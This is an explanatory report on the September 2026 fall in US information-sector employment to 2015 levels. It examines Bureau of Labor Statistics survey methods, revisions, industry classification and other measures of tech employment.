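# The fall of US IT employment to its lowest level since 2015

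## What was reported, and how firm the number is

Employment in the US information sector fell by 10,000 in September 2026, to 2.74 million jobs. The sector is an official group of industries that covers software publishing, telecommunications, film and sound recording, broadcasting, other publishing, data processing and web search. It had about 4 percent (120,000) fewer jobs than a year earlier, and about 12 percent fewer than at its peak of 3.12 million in late 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that measures American employment, published the September figures on October 2, 2026.

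News reports presented the decline as a fall in information technology (IT) employment and linked it to artificial intelligence (AI). *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015* (Kumar, 2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, attributed the decline to AI, layoffs and restructuring after the pandemic. It warned that the decline could affect Indian companies such as Infosys and Wipro, which depend heavily on the American market. Other explanations are that technology companies have shifted spending from staff to data centres, and that they are moving work abroad.

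The sector has about 1.7 percent of all American jobs outside farming. Its employment fell while total employment grew by more than half a million over the same twelve months.

### The count from August to November

The September figure has changed slightly since October 2. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employees on nonfarm payrolls by industry sector and selected industry detail* (2026), released on November 6, lists 2,746,000 jobs in the sector in August, 2,735,000 in September and 2,734,000 in October, a loss of 11,000 in September and 1,000 in October. The text of the bureau's December 4 release gave no figure for November and listed information among the industries with "little or no change". Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), a breakdown of the same data on a US financial news site, put November at 2.74 million, up 1,000 on the month and down 109,000 over the year.

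| Month of 2026 | First estimate of change | Estimate on November 6 | Level (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | −23,000 | −21,000 | 2,746 |
| September | −10,000 | −11,000 | 2,735 |
| October | −1,000 | −1,000 | 2,734 |
| November | +1,000 | | 2,739 |

The November level in the last row can be calculated from Wolf Street's yearly change (2,848,000 in November 2025, less 109,000) or its three-month change (2,746,000 in August, less 7,000). Both give 2,739,000. This is 5,000 higher than the October level in the table because employment rose by 1,000 in November and the December release revised October up by about 4,000.

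Telecommunications lost 4,900 jobs in September and broadcasting and content providers lost 3,600, together three quarters of the sector's fall. Publishing, which includes software publishers, lost 2,600. Data processing, web hosting and computing infrastructure, the industry closest to what most people mean by IT, lost 900. In August, by contrast, data processing and hosting had the largest loss, 8,000 of the 23,000 jobs first estimated lost in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) for that month.

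The description "lowest since 2015" is also uncertain. In a passage on the pandemic hiring boom, Kumar writes that employment in the sector grew from about 2.61 million in March, without giving the year, to more than 3.12 million towards the end of 2022. If that March was during the pandemic, as the passage suggests, employment was lower then than it is now, and the current level is the lowest since 2015 only if those months are excluded. Wolf Street's statement that employment has dropped to 2015 levels is true either way.

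### How the payroll survey works

The figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers, known as the payroll survey or establishment survey. According to the technical note to *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October, the bureau collects payroll records each month from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which run about 622,000 worksites. The sample covers about 26 percent of all nonfarm payroll jobs, and about 46 percent of the sampled establishments have fewer than 20 employees. The bureau designs the sample to make the total for each state, across all industries, as reliable as possible, so a national figure for one small sector is something of a by-product.

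Every employer reports on the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Anyone who worked or received pay for any part of that period, even a single hour, counts as employed, as does anyone on paid leave. In its November 2025 release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics added that people still receiving severance pay count too. A programmer dismissed in August but kept on the payroll until the end of October is therefore included in the September and October figures and leaves the count in November. For the same reason, the September figure does not include some job cuts that companies had announced by the middle of that month.

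The survey counts jobs, so a person with two employers is counted twice. It excludes self-employed people who have not incorporated a business, so if a company replaces ten employees with ten such freelancers, the survey records a loss of ten jobs.

The bureau then assigns each worksite to an industry according to its main activity, using the 2022 edition of the North American Industry Classification System, the standard list of industry codes. The assignment does not depend on the worker's occupation or the company's public image. Wolf Street gives the example of a job at an Amazon fulfilment centre, which counts in transportation and warehousing, not retail. Similarly, a software engineer in a bank's offices counts in finance, and a receptionist at a software publisher counts in information. Employment in the sector can therefore fall because jobs have moved to other industries. The November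 6 edition of Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) states that many of the sector's former workers now do similar work at sites with a different code, but it does not say how many.

The bureau estimates national employment using worksites in its sample that reported in both the current and the previous month. It divides this month's employment at those sites by last month's and multiplies the previous estimate by the result. If employment at the matched sites in an industry of 500,000 jobs fell by 0.4 percent, the new estimate is 498,000, before any allowance for new firms. The bureau does this for detailed industries and adds up the results. Because each month's estimate builds on the one before, a small error that recurs in the same direction accumulates until data from outside the survey correct it.

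New firms are the most likely source of such an error, because a business that opened last month is not yet in the sample. The bureau adjusts for this in two steps. First, it treats sampled firms that closed as if they had followed the same trend as the surviving ones, so the jobs it fails to subtract roughly offset the jobs it misses at new firms. Then it adds a statistical forecast of the remaining difference between openings and closures, based on the pattern of the past five years and current sample data. The method works well as long as firms open and close at about the usual pace.

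The last step is seasonal adjustment, which removes the rises and falls that recur at the same time each year. Before adjustment, the sector went from 2,759,000 jobs in August to 2,732,000 in September, a loss of 27,000. The bureau attributed 16,000 of that to the time of year, which left the headline loss of 11,000. That number therefore depends on a judgement about what a normal September looks like. Most of the seasonal part was in film and sound recording, where the raw count fell by about 18,000 and the adjusted count rose by 600. In October, the whole sector gained 5,000 jobs before adjustment but lost 1,000 after it.

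### The margin of error

Any sample can differ by chance from the whole it represents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore gives a range that has about a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure. For the monthly change in total employment, the range is plus or minus 122,000. If the survey shows a gain of 50,000, the true change is probably between a loss of 72,000 and a gain of 172,000, so we cannot be confident that employment rose.

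The technical note gives this margin for the total and not for the information sector. A rough substitute is possible. If chance errors in different industries are independent, and if their variance grows in proportion to the number of jobs, then a sector's margin is the total's margin multiplied by the square root of the sector's share of employment:

122,000 × √(2,735 ÷ 159,128) ≈ 16,000

The 16,000 figure is a rule-of-thumb estimate, not an official one. Information has many very large employers, which a sample captures well, and that would make the true margin smaller. Film producers hire and release people in bursts, which would make it larger. We can check the estimate against the bureau's wording, because the bureau generally tests changes at the 90 percent level before describing them. In August it announced that the information industry had lost jobs, based on an estimated loss of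 23,000. In October it described a loss of 1,000 as little change. The threshold should lie between those two numbers, as 16,000 does.

By that measure, the fall of 10,000 jobs in September could be due to chance. The sector may have lost 26,000 jobs that month or gained 6,000, so the September figure on its own is weak evidence of a decline.

If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel over twelve months, and the margin of error for a yearly change is about 3.5 times the monthly one (the square root of 12), or some 55,000. The loss of 120,000 over the year is more than twice that. Averaging several months gives steadier figures and almost the same result. The average for August to October 2026 is 119,000 below the average for the same months of 2025.

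The direction of the monthly changes supports the same reading. In the monthly levels that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) published on November 6, the sector lost jobs in 19 of the 21 months from February 2025 to October 2026. It gained 1,000 in March 2026 and 4,000 in July 2026. Many of these changes were too small to mean much alone, but chance errors around a stable level would have produced far more gains.

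### Monthly revisions

The bureau publishes its first estimate for each month before all employers have replied. It revises the estimate in each of the next two months as late reports arrive, and recalculates the seasonal factors at the same time. After the second revision, it treats the estimate as final until the yearly correction.

September's total for all industries was revised twice, and the totals for the two months before were no more stable. On October 2 the bureau reported a gain of 29,000 jobs, the figure given in PBS News' *Disappointing 29,000 jobs added in September as unemployment ticks up* (2026). On November 6 it raised the figure to 60,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) for November, released on December 4, lowered it to 3,000.

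| Month of 2026 | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | −23,000 | +21,000 | −10,000 |
| August | +162,000 | +133,000 | +186,000 |
| September | +29,000 | +60,000 | +3,000 |

July's third estimate comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Earnings Summary Table B* (2026). The first estimate showed a loss, the second a gain and the third a loss. These changes are all smaller than the sampling margin of 122,000, so none of them is evidence that something went wrong. Final estimates are also subject to that margin because they are still based on a sample, even after revisions complete it.

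The information sector's revisions are smaller in absolute terms, but they may explain an inconsistency in the October news reports. Kumar reported that the sector lost 24,000 jobs over three months. But the bureau had estimated August's loss at 23,000 on September 4 and September's at 10,000 on October 2, a total of 33,000 for those two months. For the three-month figure to be right, either the sector grew strongly in July or the bureau had lowered its estimate of August's loss.

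With August left at −23,000, July would need a gain of 9,000, because 9 − 23 − 10 = −24. The bureau's table of levels rules this out. It has 2,763,000 jobs in June and 2,767,000 in July, a gain of 4,000. Both months had been through their second revision by October 2, so those levels should be the ones that stood on that day. August's change is then the only unknown:

4 + August − 10 = −24, so August = −18

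The bureau must therefore have reduced August's loss from 23,000 to 18,000 between September 4 and October 2. It then raised the loss to 21,000 on November 6. Kumar's other figures confirm this reconstruction. June's level minus 24,000 is 2,739,000, which rounds to the reported 2.74 million. Subtracting the reported yearly loss of 120,000 from September 2025's level of 2,859,000 also gives 2,739,000.

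The three months that Kumar added up now come to a loss of 28,000 instead of 24,000. The level has hardly changed in the meantime, and November's count of 2,739,000 matches the bureau's first figure for September.

Three-month totals are a poor guide to the sector's direction, because one bad month can dominate them. Wolf Street reported a three-month loss of 33,000 jobs in its November edition and 7,000 in its December edition. The loss shrank almost entirely because August was no longer one of the three months counted.

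### The gap in October 2025

A federal government shutdown in October 2025 left a gap in the statistics that affects comparisons with a year earlier. Trading Economics' *US Economy Likely Added 50K Jobs in September* (2025) reported that the bureau had delayed its September 2025 report and cancelled the one for October. The shutdown mainly affected the household survey, which covers about 60,000 households each month and provides the unemployment rate. Its interviewers ask people what they did in a particular week, and the bureau said that it could not collect or reconstruct the answers afterwards, so there is no official unemployment rate for October 2025.

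The shutdown disrupted the payroll survey less, since employers keep records and could report late. The survey produced a figure for October 2025, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) revised the month's total change from a loss of 105,000 jobs to a loss of 173,000, and the current estimate is a loss of 140,000. The information sector series has no missing month and shows 2,853,000 jobs in October 2025, so the yearly loss of 119,000 reported for October 2026 uses actual estimates for both months. The September comparison is more reliable still, because the September 2025 pay period came before the shutdown.

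### The benchmark revision

Once a year, the bureau checks its payroll survey against a nearly complete count of employment in March. The count comes from the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers must file with their state (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The difference between the count and the survey's estimate for that month is the benchmark revision. The bureau announces a preliminary figure in late summer, without changing the official series, and applies the final one the following February. Over ten years, the average size of the revision to total employment, up or down, has been 0.2 percent.

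The correction for March 2025 was much larger. The preliminary estimate lowered total employment by 911,000, or 0.6 percent. Fox Business' *US job growth through March revised lower by 911K* put the information sector's share at 67,000, which is about 2.3 percent of the sector's jobs. In percentage terms, the survey had overstated employment in this sector by nearly four times as much as in the economy as a whole. Spread over the twelve months to March 2025, the sector's error comes to about 5,600 jobs a month, more than half the fall that made news in September 2026. The monthly reports don't reveal this kind of error because it is in the same direction each time.

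Sources differ on the size of the final downward revision to total employment in March 2025. Continuum Economics' *U.S. March 2026 Non-Farm Payroll Benchmark Revised Down by a Marginal 79k* (2026) gives 862,000, while Sheehan's *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* (2026) gives 898,000. The most likely reason is that one figure is seasonally adjusted and the other is not. The current levels for the information sector and the comparison with 2015 already include the final revision for that month.

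These figures do not yet include the correction for March 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its preliminary estimate of that correction on August 28 in the *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026). Continuum Economics reports a cut of only 79,000 to total employment, but the revision lowers private employment by 178,000. Retail has the largest cut, at 155,000, and transportation and warehousing has the largest increase, at 135,000. The correction for the information sector may therefore not be small, even though the correction to the total is.

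If the sector's correction were as large as the preliminary one of 2025, but upward, the level for September 2026 would rise by the full 67,000, to about 2.80 million. The level for September 2025 would rise by about half as much, because the bureau spreads each correction evenly over the months between one March and the next. The loss over the year would shrink from the 124,000 in the November 6 figures to about 90,000. A downward correction of the same size would increase the loss to nearly 160,000.

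The timing of the decline is less certain than its size. On current figures, the sector lost 24,000 jobs between January and October 2025 and another 50,000 in January and February 2026, which looks like a sudden acceleration. The bureau will revise the figures for those months in its next benchmark, due in February 2027. Continuum Economics expects the bureau to lower its total employment figures for the second and third quarters of 2025 and raise those for the fourth. If the information sector followed the same pattern, more of its losses would fall in the middle of 2025 and fewer at the end.

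## What the information sector includes and leaves out

The "IT employment" in the October news reports is employment in the information sector, code 51 in the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). Kumar refers to the information technology industry in the opening sentence, but then attributes the figures to the information sector and lists broadcasting and film among its industries. The article's one-month, three-month and twelve-month losses also match those the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed under "Information" for September 2026. The bureau's table gives official 90 percent margins of error for the sector of 15,200 for the monthly change and 39,900 for the yearly change. The monthly margin is close to the rough estimate above, but the yearly margin is narrower, so the yearly loss is more certain than that estimate suggested.

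Other news outlets use the figure in the same way. TechRepublic's *Tech Employment Falls Again as US Economy Loses 92,000 Jobs* (March 2026) based its headline on the information sector's loss of 11,000 jobs in February.

### The official definition

In its sector profile, *Information*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the information sector by three activities: producing and distributing information and cultural products, providing the means to transmit them or other data and communications, and processing data. The sector therefore includes film studios, which produce cultural products; telephone companies, which transmit communications; and web hosting companies, which process data.

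The combination dates from 1997, when the United States, Canada and Mexico developed the classification. In an archived explanation, the Census Bureau says that the sector is meant to cover industries that turn information into a commodity. Films and software are alike in this respect because the producer makes the work once and sells it to many customers.

Each additional digit in an industry code narrows the category. Code 51 is information, 513 is publishing and 5132 is software publishing. The monthly employment figures divide the sector into six three-digit industries.

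### The six component industries

The latest breakdown is for October 2026, in the release that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on November 6.

| Component industry | Jobs, October 2026 | Share of sector |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing, including software | 880,000 | 32% |
| Telecommunications | 559,100 | 20% |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 454,800 | 17% |
| Film and sound recording | 328,400 | 12% |
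| Broadcasting and content providers | 327,600 | 12% |
| Web search portals, libraries, archives and other information services | 184,300 | 7% |
| Total | 2,734,200 | 100% |

Publishing is the largest component. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the monthly release combines software publishers with publishers of newspapers, magazines, books and directories. State figures provide a minimum for software. Software publishers had 102,200 jobs in California in September 2025 and 82,500 in Washington state in March 2026, according to FRED's *All Employees*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Together, the two states have about 185,000 software publishing jobs, a fifth of national employment in publishing.

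Information technology in the everyday sense makes up an estimated 30 to 56 percent of the sector's jobs. Hosting and search have 639,000 jobs, including some in libraries and archives. Adding the 185,000 software jobs in California and Washington brings the total to about 824,000, or 30 percent of the sector. The share would be 56 percent if every publishing job were in software. Counting telecommunications as IT would add another 20 percentage points.

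*ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026), an article on the economics news site EconReporter, instead counts telecommunications, hosting and search as IT and the sector's other three industries as media. On the October figures, this makes the sector 44 percent IT and 56 percent media. All software publishers fall under media, so the article's conclusion that media industries account for most of the jobs lost since 2022 depends partly on how many of the lost publishing jobs were in software.

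### Technology work outside the sector

The largest omission is computer systems design and related services, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts in professional and business services. This industry includes custom programming and much IT consulting. It had 2,354,000 jobs in October 2026, 86 percent as many as the whole information sector. Over the previous year it lost about 26,000 jobs, or 1.1 percent, while the information sector lost 4.2 percent.

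The official description of the information sector, which World of Taxonomy's *51 Information* reproduces, excludes workplaces that mainly design custom software. A company that writes an accounting program and sells it to thousands of customers is a publisher, while a company that writes one for a single client provides a professional service, even though their programmers may do almost identical work.

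Computer hardware counts as manufacturing. Makers of computers and electronic products had 1,008,000 jobs in October, including 377,000 in semiconductors and other electronic components and 100,000 in computers and related equipment. Online shops count as retail trade. Commercial research laboratories mostly fall under scientific research and development services, an industry with 925,000 jobs that covers much more than computing.

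The payroll survey counts technology staff at banks, hospitals and government agencies in their employer's industry. Its monthly figure for the information sector covers only private employers. The bureau's profile lists about 5,700 government workplaces under code 51, many of them presumably public libraries, but the survey counts their staff in government. The reported "IT employment" therefore includes librarians in private archives but excludes software engineers at the tax authority.

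### How a workplace gets its code

The classification applies to individual business locations, called establishments, and a large company may have hundreds of them under different codes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reconstruction of CES time series* (2024) explains that the bureau collects the information for these codes through a supplement to employers' quarterly unemployment insurance tax reports. If one location has two activities with separate payroll records, the bureau treats them as two establishments. Without separate records, the whole location gets the code of its main activity.

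Everyone on an establishment's payroll counts in that establishment's industry. At a software publisher, this includes lawyers, accountants, salespeople and any cleaners the company employs itself. If the company hires a cleaning contractor instead, the cleaners count in services to buildings, which is part of professional and business services. A programmer who works there through a temporary staffing agency counts in temporary help services. A company can therefore reduce employment in the information sector by outsourcing work, even if the same people continue to do it.

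The information sector includes many workers who are not programmers. In 2025 it employed 107,140 customer service representatives and 94,140 telecommunications equipment installers and repairers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Together they held about 7 percent of the sector's jobs.

The rule also ignores everything but the main activity, as Wilse-Samson's *C. NAICS Codes Quick Reference* points out. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees at one site earns most of its money from packaged software but gradually takes on more custom projects. Once custom work becomes its main activity and the bureau updates the code, all 1,000 jobs move from the information sector to computer systems design, although nobody has lost a job.

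Wilse-Samson notes that a corporate head office may have a different industry code from the company's operating sites. Many head offices are classified under "management of companies and enterprises", which had 2,631,000 jobs in October across all types of business. Some managers, lawyers and programmers at technology companies are probably counted there.

### What the 2022 revision changed

The three countries review the codes every five years. The Office of Management and Budget (2021), the White House office that sets federal statistical standards, told agencies to use the 2022 edition for data from January 2022 on. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted it for the payroll survey on February 3, 2023. The bureau says the switch moved about 10 percent of the jobs in the survey to a different industry, with the major changes in retail trade and information.

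The main change, the Census Bureau explains, was that a company's use of the internet no longer determines its industry. The 2017 edition put online publishers, online broadcasters and search engines in one industry, which the 2022 edition split among eight codes according to what each business provides. Online newspapers joined printed ones in publishing. Streaming services and social networks joined radio and television in broadcasting and content providers. Search portals now share a category with libraries and archives.

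A programmer at a social network therefore counts toward employment in broadcasting and content providers, which Cloud Y classes as media. This is a second reason the six components do not divide neatly into technology and media.

In retail, the revision removed the separate category for sellers without stores. An online shoe seller used to be classified under electronic shopping and is now classified as a shoe retailer, like a physical shoe store. It was outside the information sector before the revision and still is.

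Changing the industry codes could create a false rise or fall in a long series, so the bureau also recalculated its historical figures. For each old industry, it measured what share of the jobs belonged to each new industry in March 2022. It then applied the same shares to earlier months, usually back to 1990. If 30 percent of the jobs in an old category went to broadcasting in March 2022, the bureau assigned 30 percent of that category's 2015 jobs to broadcasting, even if the real share was different then.

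The revision makes comparisons with 2015 less reliable for individual components such as broadcasting. It has little effect on the sector's total, because the new series that replaced the old internet category are all within the information sector. The revision therefore doesn't plausibly explain the sector's fall to its 2015 level.

### Hard cases

The table applies the main-activity rule to seven workers.

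| Worker | Where the job counts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Film editor at a studio | Information: film and sound recording | The workplace produces films |
| Line technician at a telephone company | Information: telecommunications | The workplace provides communications |
| Programmer at a bank | Financial activities | The workplace provides banking |
| Consultant at an outsourcing firm in Texas | Professional and business services: computer systems design | The workplace provides IT services to clients |
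| Chip designer | Manufacturing if at a chip factory; otherwise uncertain | A design office may have a different main activity |
| Warehouse worker at Amazon | Transportation and warehousing | The workplace stores and ships goods |
| Researcher at an AI laboratory | Uncertain | The workplace may sell software, provide computing or do research |

A film editor counts in the information sector only if they have an employer, because the official description excludes independent freelancers who create artistic works. A line technician's classification also depends on the employer. If a telephone company pays a construction firm to lay its cables, the work counts in construction.

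A programmer who works in a bank's branch or main office is counted among the 1,346,000 people in commercial banking, and no monthly industry figure separates programmers from tellers. The classification is less certain when the technology staff work at a separate site. An office that mainly runs the bank's servers could be classified as data processing, which would put its staff in the information sector, while one that mainly writes software for the branches could be classified as computer systems design.

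The Texas consultant counts as an American worker even if the firm is Indian, because the survey covers workplaces in the United States whoever owns them. If the firm mainly runs data centres for clients, however, its workplace may count as data processing, which is part of the information sector. Most American consultants at Infosys and Wipro, the companies in Kumar's warning, are probably in computer systems design and so outside the headline figure. The decline could still affect these companies if their clients are in the information sector.

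Chip designers are harder to place because many chip companies pay other firms to manufacture their products. Depending on how the bureau interprets a site's main activity, it could count the designers there in any of several industries outside the information sector: manufacturing, engineering services, research and development, or even wholesale trade, since the company sells goods that someone else makes.

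Amazon has workplaces in several sectors. Employees at a data centre that rents out computing power count in computing infrastructure, which is part of the information sector, while warehouse staff count elsewhere. How much layoffs at Amazon lower the information figure, if at all, therefore depends on which sites lose staff.

It is least clear where researchers at AI laboratories are counted. The United States settled the current codes in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, and none of the information sector's six components is specific to AI. A laboratory that mainly sells access to a finished model resembles a software publisher, and one that mainly provides computing capacity to other businesses resembles a hosting company, both of which are in the information sector. If research is still the laboratory's main activity, its staff belong in scientific research and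 development services, which is part of professional and business services. Wolf Street writes that professional and business services has jobs in AI and social media. The bureau keeps individual employers' records confidential, so outsiders cannot look up a particular laboratory's code. Growth in AI companies may therefore be adding jobs to the information sector, to other sectors, or to both.

### What the figure can show about programmers

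The payroll survey does not record employees' occupations. It does separate supervisors from other staff, and 2,193,000 of the 2,739,000 jobs first reported for September were nonsupervisory. But that group includes programmers, camera operators and call centre workers.

The sector's employment and the number of employed programmers can therefore change separately. If a telephone company dismisses 100 customer service representatives, the sector loses 100 jobs and no programmer is affected. If a software publisher dismisses 100 programmers and a bank hires them, the sector also loses 100 jobs, but the number of employed programmers stays the same. If a hospital dismisses 100 programmers, the number of employed programmers falls and the sector's employment does not change.

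A large fall in programming jobs across the economy would probably reduce the sector's employment, since software publishers and hosting companies employ many programmers. A fall in the sector's employment is much weaker evidence that programming jobs have fallen, because at least 44 percent of the sector's jobs are in telecommunications, film and broadcasting, and millions of technology jobs are in other sectors. Only data on occupations can show whether the number of programmers has fallen.

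## What other measures of technology employment show

On October 2, 2026, the same day the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the information sector's low, CompTIA (2026) announced that employers' demand for technology workers had reached a three-year high. Employers posted 272,040 new technology jobs in September, 16 percent more than a year earlier, according to the press release as carried by Targeted News Service.

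The two announcements are compatible, because the bureau counted jobs and CompTIA counted job advertisements. CompTIA, which sells IT training and certification, also publishes two monthly employment figures, one for the tech industry and one for tech occupations. TechServe Alliance, a trade association of IT and engineering staffing firms, publishes an index of IT employment. None of these three measures has fallen nearly as far as employment in the information sector.

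### How each measure is built

The tech industry count comes from the payroll survey, like the information sector figure, but it combines different industries. It includes everyone who works at a technology company, whether they write software or sell it. CompTIA put the total for December 2025 at about 5.3 million. CompTIA's *Tech Jobs Report* for May (2026) lists five groups.

| Group | Jobs, May 2026 | Change from April | Official sector |
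|---|---|---|---|
| IT services, custom software and systems design | 2,373,900 | +1,700 | Professional and business services |
| Computers, semiconductors and components | 993,300 | +900 | Manufacturing |
| Telecommunications | 574,300 | −400 | Information |
| Cloud infrastructure, data processing and hosting | 466,100 | +3,700 | Information |
| Search, platforms and other information services | 180,600 | +900 | Information |

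Only 27 percent of these jobs are in the information sector, and more than half are in systems design. The count excludes film, broadcasting and newspapers.

The five groups add up to 4.59 million jobs, about 650,000 fewer than the January total of 5.25 million in HRTech Cube's *CompTIA*, a copy of that month's press release. The missing jobs are probably at software publishers, which the bureau's first monthly release does not separate from other publishers. If so, software accounts for about three quarters of publishing jobs, and IT in the everyday sense makes up about 47 percent of the information sector, near the middle of the earlier estimate of 30 to 56 percent.

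The monthly change in tech industry jobs seems to exclude software publishers. The five changes in the table add up to 6,800 jobs, close to the roughly 6,700 that Georgia CEO's *Tech Hiring Lifts National Job Growth, Demonstrates Rising Demand for Tech Talent* (2026) gives for the whole industry. Heavy layoffs at software publishers might therefore not show up in this measure at first.

The count of tech occupations comes from the household survey. It includes programmers at banks and hospitals and excludes accountants at software companies. CompTIA's *State of the Tech Workforce 2026* (2026) estimates that 40 percent of technology professionals work for technology companies and 60 percent for employers in other industries.

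CompTIA's *Tech hiring lifts national job growth, demonstrates rising demand for tech talent* gives a total of 5.9 million people in tech occupations in May, while the January release gave more than 6.6 million. The monthly changes add up to a gain of 211,000 from March to May, so a real drop of that size would have required a loss of about 900,000 in February alone. More likely, CompTIA changed which occupations it counts. The totals from before and after that change can't be meaningfully compared, so only the monthly changes are usable.

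TechServe also uses data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but its monthly announcements do not list the industries or occupations in the index. The yearly changes it reports imply a total of about 5.3 million jobs. The monthly changes are only a few thousand, which suggests that the index relies mainly on the payroll survey, since the household survey produces much larger swings.

CompTIA's *Technology sector adds jobs as employer demand for tech talent remains strong* (2026) takes its job posting data from Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements. "New" postings are those that employers added during the month. "Active" postings also include older advertisements that are still open.

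### Results for 2026

The information sector column gives the bureau's November 6 estimates for months up to October and its first estimate for November. The other columns give first estimates. "Up" and "down" show only the direction of change.

| Month of 2026 | Information sector | Tech industry | Tech occupations | Tech unemployment | IT index | New tech postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
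| January | −50,000 with February | −20,200 | −2,000 | 3.6% | | 220,000 |
| February | see January | +5,100 | | | | 230,000 |
| March | +1,000 | −15,000 | −118,000 | 3.9% | | 254,000 |
| April | down | −6,300 | +260,000 | 3.5% | | 271,000 |
| May | down | +6,700 | +69,000 | 3.1% | | up |
| June | down | | up | 2.9% | | up |
| July | +4,000 | +3,700 | −26,000 | 2.8% | +1,800 | 260,000 |
| August | −21,000 | −14,700 | +86,000 | 3.1% | −3,500 | 252,000 |
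| September | −11,000 | | | | | 272,000 |
| October | −1,000 | +7,200 | +26,000 | | | up |
| November | +1,000 | | up | | | |

Employment fell in both the information sector and the tech industry in January. CompTIA's *Job postings for future hiring a positive* (2026) attributed most of the tech industry's loss to telecommunications, which is part of both. TechIntelPro's *CompTIA tech jobs grow by 5100 in Feb* reported a small gain in tech jobs, which came from IT services and systems design. The information sector does not include those jobs.

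March was the weakest month for technology workers by CompTIA's figures, yet it was one of the few in which the information sector grew. According to TechIntelPro's *Tech Employment Drops 15,000 Jobs in March 2026 as Postings Rise 9.7%* (2026), the tech industry lost 15,000 jobs, 13,200 of them in IT services and systems design. Employment in tech occupations fell by 118,000, and their unemployment rate rose to 3.9 percent, although active job postings rose to more than 537,000. Information-sector employment can therefore understate job losses among programmers as well as overstate them.

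In April the two CompTIA measures moved in opposite directions. Business Journal Daily's *New tech job postings hit a 3-year high in April* reported that tech occupations gained 260,000 jobs, while CompTIA's *New tech job postings hit three year high* reported that the tech industry lost about 6,300, mainly in telecommunications and hosting.

Employment in the tech industry and in tech occupations diverged again in August. CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026), published on September 4, described both changes. Channel Dive (2026), a trade news site, reported that the tech industry had lost about 14,700 jobs, which CompTIA thought might reflect recent layoffs at American technology companies. Employment in tech occupations rose by 86,000, but their unemployment rate also rose, from 2.8 to 3.1 percent. Employment and unemployment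 can rise together if more people start looking for work, but the sample is so small that chance is an equally good explanation.

TechServe's IT employment index also fell in August, but by only 3,459 jobs. TechServe Alliance's *IT Employment Shows Little Movement as Technology Hiring Remains Selective* (2026) reports that employment was still 14,742 jobs, or 0.28 percent, higher than a year earlier. That yearly gain was down from 23,662 jobs in July, according to TechServe Alliance's *IT Employment Posts Modest Gain in July as Broader Labor Market Cools* (2026). The information sector, by comparison, lost about 4 percent of its jobs in the year to September.

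Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the job site Glassdoor, told Channel Dive that tech sector employment in July was 4 percent below its 2022 peak. Information sector employment was about 11 percent below its own peak that month. Despite the smaller decline in tech, Zhao thought job opportunities there were probably scarcer than during the 2008 crisis.

CompTIA's reports became more positive in the autumn. In November it announced that the tech industry had added 7,200 jobs in October and that tech occupations had grown by 26,000, according to Targeted News Service. On December 4, CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) reported that employers had added tech workers in November and that hiring activity was well ahead of the previous year. According to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), the general jobs report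 that day showed that employers in all industries had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, though unemployment fell to 4 percent.

Commercial interest may affect how these organizations present their figures. CompTIA has awarded more than four million certifications and benefits if people believe that employers want technology skills. Its headlines often feature whichever measure looks best. Tech industry employment fell in both April and August, but the April headline featured job postings and the August headline featured tech occupations. However, CompTIA described tech hiring as "stuck" in its headline on the December 2025 figures.

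TechServe's chief executive, Mark Roberts, said companies' investments in technology were ["not translating into broad-based workforce expansion"]. His caution has some credibility because staffing firms also benefit when people believe technology workers are in demand.

### How reliable the occupation figures are

The monthly changes in tech occupations look dramatic beside those of the other measures, mainly because the sample is small. The 60,000 households in the survey each represent about 2,200 of the country's roughly 130 million. The 5.9 million tech workers correspond to only about 2,700 people in the survey. For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the 90 percent level would be:

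1.645 × √2,700 × 2,200 ≈ 188,000

This is a rough margin for the total. The margin for a monthly change should be similar, because about three quarters of the households stay in the survey from one month to the next. Households that do not respond make both margins larger. Of the changes in the table, only April's gain of 260,000 is clearly too large to be chance.

CompTIA (2025) reported in September that tech occupations had gained 247,000 workers in August alone, and said that such unexpectedly large swings would even out over the year. The figures are not seasonally adjusted.

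Adding several months together makes the trend only a little clearer. The seven monthly changes available between January and October 2026 add up to a gain of 295,000, but only 35,000 without April. Employment in tech occupations has probably not shrunk much in 2026, but no stronger conclusion can be drawn from the data.

The unemployment rate for tech occupations has the same sampling problem, and it also leaves some people out. As CompTIA notes, it counts people as unemployed only if they have actively looked for work in the past four weeks. A programmer who stops looking is no longer counted, and if one takes a job as a driver, the survey records an employed driver. Graduates who have never worked are also left out, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. The rate can therefore be low even when young programmers struggle to find work.

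### Why postings can rise while employment falls

A job posting is a sign that an employer may hire, but many postings are for jobs that someone has left. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 programmers resign. If the company advertises all 10 positions and fills 8, it has added 10 postings but employs 2 fewer programmers. Employers may also leave positions open for a long time. HR Dive (2026), a news site for personnel managers, reported nearly 600,000 active tech postings in August, of which 42 percent were new. The other 58 percent had been open since at least the month before.

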